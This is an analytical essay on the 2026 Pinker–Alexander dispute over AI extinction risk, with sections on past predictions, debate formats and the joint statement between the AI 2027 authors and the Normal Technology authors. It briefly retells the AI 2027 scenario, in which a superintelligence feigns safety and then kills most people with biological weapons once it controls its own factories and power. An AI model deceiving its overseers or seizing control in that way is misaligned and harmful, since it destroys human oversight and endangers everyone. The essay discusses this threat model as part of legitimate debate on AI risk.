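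Each man also argues partly against a position the other doesn't hold. Advocates' arguments don't require a superintelligence to be omniscient, and neither does Bostrom's definition. Pinker can accept that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6 and still doubt that it could kill everyone. Alexander's examples of growing ability don't address Pinker's point about experiments. Their actual disagreement is over whether the abilities an AI would need to take over, such as long-term planning and control of physical equipment, will improve along with the abilities that have improved so far.

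### The predictions that Alexander quotes

Alexander accuses Pinker of thinking, at each stage, that AI was unlikely to get much smarter. He dates the first such prediction to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022, they argued about questions like how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-2 and GPT-3 got such questions wrong. Alexander expected later models to get them right, but Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023, Pinker noted that AI still couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander responds with a chart of AI progress since then.

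Alexander was right and Pinker was wrong on the 2022 question. Pinker also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people soon used it for all three.

But Alexander's summary is stronger than what Pinker wrote. With "Perhaps, though I doubt it", Pinker allows that he might be wrong but gives no probability, so nobody can score his claim the way they can score Marcus's 90 per cent. Whether AI has improved "exponentially" depends on the measure. The length of the tasks a model can complete may double every few months, but an exam score can't rise above 100 per cent.

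More important for the dispute as a whole, Pinker went on to write in 2022 that even if larger models avoided the old mistakes, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence, because he thought the term had no clear meaning. That is consistent, but it meant that GPT-4's success could not count against his main position. Aaronson did better here. He predicted that people would know vastly more by the end of the decade and listed some of what they would learn, including whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, which they could do by November 2026.

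Pinker's mistake about GPT-4 makes him a less reliable guide to what the next model will do, but it is much weaker evidence against his doubts about catastrophe. Similarly, the forecasters with the best short-term records in the 2022 tournament did not agree on an estimate of long-term risk.

### Attacking an idea and attacking its holders

Alexander was also angry about how Pinker had portrayed people who worry about AI. After issuing the challenge, he wrote that Pinker's main contribution to public discussion had been to make or spread claims that they are scared only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles", and that others should laugh them out of the room. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names or even publicly disagreed with him. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the scenarios, including the one where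 an AI turns human bodies into paperclips, and wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

The distinction is sound, but Pinker had not always kept to it. In March 2023 he wrote that the community worried about extinction "shares a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He described the habit as starting from a few assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. This is a reasonable argument about long chains of inference, but it is also a claim about a group that includes Alexander, who could fairly take it personally even though Pinker did not name him.

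The charge about spreading other people's claims is harder to judge. Someone who shares an article may approve of only part of it, but the people it mocks will notice the rest. Alexander's own letter calls Pinker stubborn and promises to impugn his honour, so by October both men were writing about each other's conduct as well as about AI. Both had reasons to do so, but arguing about insults takes time away from discussing what a superintelligence could do. It also makes it harder to concede anything, because a concession about AI would look like an admission of bad faith.

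Jokes and diagnoses of this kind are common on both sides, as in Cegłowski's talk and Yudkowsky's remark about "Johnny-come-lately kids." In 2022, Pinker and Aaronson disagreed almost as completely as Pinker and Alexander did later, but each began by praising the other, and Aaronson listed their points of agreement. Their exchange didn't produce agreement either, but it left a clearer record of where they differed.

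### Pinker's long answer

On 23 November, Pinker (2026) answered in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that takes nearly an hour to read. Its first heading is "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask him on stage. The essay opens with the darker ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence pretends to be safe, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in its way.

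Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, which is higher than a betting market's odds that Marco Rubio will be the Republican presidential candidate in 2028. He also notes that 2027 was then only six weeks away. This is a little unfair, since *AI 2027* gave that year only as the most likely one, but Pinker does mention that the median dates were "somewhat longer".

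A satire by Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, summarizes much of the rest of the quarrel by awarding points in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Pinker calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points", meaning that nobody has data from which to calculate them, which is broadly true. But calling a scenario preposterous is also an estimate, a very low one, with no more data behind it. Refusing to give a number makes the estimate harder to check without making it more reliable.

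According to Robbins, Alexander and Pinker also disagree about what goals a machine could have. Alexander thinks that training can give an AI goals its builders never intended. Pinker had written in 2022 that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so somebody has to build it into the system. This is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Pinker infers that a superintelligence would have no reason to want power, while Bostrom infers that it would have no reason to be kind. The shared premise alone supports neither conclusion. Both also depend on what goals training produces, which researchers can study in existing models.

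Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether AI will keep depending on people for chips and electricity. Pinker, like Richards and colleagues, thinks this dependence protects against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over control of both voluntarily, because it will be profitable or convenient. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits until it has its own factories and solar panels before turning on people. This dispute is as much about human choices as machine capabilities, and it could become a useful crux. Both men could track how much of the work of making chips and running power stations still needs people, and say in advance what level would worry or reassure them.

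Pinker and Alexander also argue about whether AI systems can suffer. Pinker calls concern for their suffering "depraved", presumably because so many people and animals need help. Alexander points to a pattern inside a model that represents pain, and compares doubters to surgeons who once operated on infants without anesthesia. This part of their exchange depends most on moral values, and neither man's view has much bearing on whether AI will kill anyone.

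In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests' disputes about existential risk were about cause and effect far more often than values. Most of the other points between Pinker and Alexander fit that pattern. Both want humanity to survive and prosper, but they disagree about whether greater intelligence brings greater power, whether training produces unwanted goals, and whether dependence on human labour would restrain an AI. The first half of their argument, about what counts as intelligence, is harder to classify. The study had a category for definitions, but Pinker argues that without a good definition, the claims about cause and effect have no clear meaning. Evidence alone won't resolve that dispute, because the two would first have to agree on what they are measuring.

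### How much they agree

Robbins's fictional Rand complains that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and should be regulated by governments but not banned. She tells them that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are quarrelling about. But Pinker favours safeguards such as making companies pay for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Robbins also reports that Alexander finds only two futures acceptable. Either alignment research succeeds, or minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. He therefore opposes a ban now but would want one if the research failed.

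On 18 November, five days before his long answer appeared, Pinker signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organized the statement and had also published the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so signing it does not commit anyone to a view about superintelligence. But Pinker, who calls most doom scenarios preposterous, had joined some of the people who believe them in criticizing an AI company's safety record. His arguments with Alexander don't imply that he trusts the companies.

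Four days after the long answer, Pinker made his case again on a podcast, in an episode that Shermer (2026) titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. Alexander had replied on his own blog. Both chose places where many people already liked them, so each side's followers could easily follow one half of the exchange and skip the other.

### A debate with an audience vote

Pinker has a low opinion of staged debates. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes one held on 22 June 2023, in which four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in front of a sold-out hall in Toronto. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. The audience voted before and after the debate.

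Before the Munk debate on whether AI is an existential threat, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* reports an official swing of three points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners because the side that gains votes wins. Nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. A reporter could truthfully write either that the skeptics won or that the crowd thought AI was an existential threat, and Munk Debates (2023) itself promoted an article with the second kind of headline.

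The same notice says that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, but a swing of three points doesn't show that. In an audience of a hundred, it could mean that three people moved from yes to no and nobody moved the other way, or that 20 moved from yes to no and 17 moved from no to yes, so that 37 changed their minds. It is impossible to tell which happened from the vote totals before and after the debate. Kestin and Soares could tell at their Harvard event because they matched each person's answers.

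Two of Pinker's complaints fit this debate well. The motion reduced a complicated question to two options, and someone who put the risk at 5 per cent, like the median researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey, could reasonably vote either way. The audience was also made up of people who had bought tickets to hear about the subject. His other two complaints can't be tested this way, because we can't tell from the vote whether people responded to arguments, jokes or a confident manner.

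Speakers may also find it hard to change their minds in a staged debate. A week before his debate, LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Conceding on stage that the risk was even 2 per cent would have meant taking that back in front of a full hall, and his team would probably have lost.

None of this shows that written exchanges work better. Pinker and Alexander wrote thousands of words to each other and ended no closer on the main question. Writing has the more modest advantage that readers can compare a quotation with its source, as they can with "Perhaps, though I doubt it".

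Organizers can also change the format. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, an "anti-debate" whose format the organizers described as experimental, the speakers first argued about whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to markets and company executives. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and criticize his own arguments. Finally, they looked for a synthesis or a new solution. This format tests whether people understand each other, which an audience vote doesn't, though the organizers still asked viewers whom they had found more compelling.

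### A statement that both sides signed

Kokotajlo also took part in one of the few public exchanges between the two camps that produced a joint text. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, much as electricity and the internet did. Readers treated the two texts as competing views. That November, authors from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk magazine.

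The statement says that AI will behave like a normal technology as long as it falls short of what the statement calls strong AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across all mental tasks. It also says that strong AGI would *not* be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The *AI 2027* side conceded the first claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded the second. Both sides could accept these claims because they are conditional and don't require anyone to say whether or when strong AGI will arrive.

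They also agreed that AI would soon pass most existing tests while still failing at some mundane tasks, that strong AGI might not arrive in the 2020s, and that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They thought that nobody has solved alignment and that people shouldn't let AI make important decisions or control critical systems. On policy, they supported transparency, audits and governments that understand the industry well enough to notice a secret intelligence explosion.

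Some critics and advocates have agreed on policy without settling their disagreement about how soon strong AGI will come and how quickly the world would change afterwards. Their agreement is still useful because measures such as audits make sense under either forecast. A proposal to halt AI development would have been much harder to include, since its value depends on the questions they left open.

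The way they worked probably helped. Both groups had already published detailed accounts of what they expected, so they could compare particular claims. Nobody would declare a winner, and a joint text can include only sentences that every author accepts, which rules out the kind of disputed paraphrase that Pinker and Alexander fought over. The authors had also chosen to look for agreement, whereas Alexander wanted to make Pinker answer for his past writing. One case of each kind is too few to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the people willing to use it.

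Pinker and Alexander could use the same method to write a joint text. They might agree that AI will keep improving at most of the tasks people now test, that the need for experiments will limit how fast it can advance some sciences, and that an AI able to run its own power stations and chip factories would be more dangerous than one that can't. Writing such a text would not bring their estimates of the probability of extinction closer together. The *Common Ground* statement doesn't give its authors' probabilities from before and after they wrote it, so readers can't tell whether their estimates changed.
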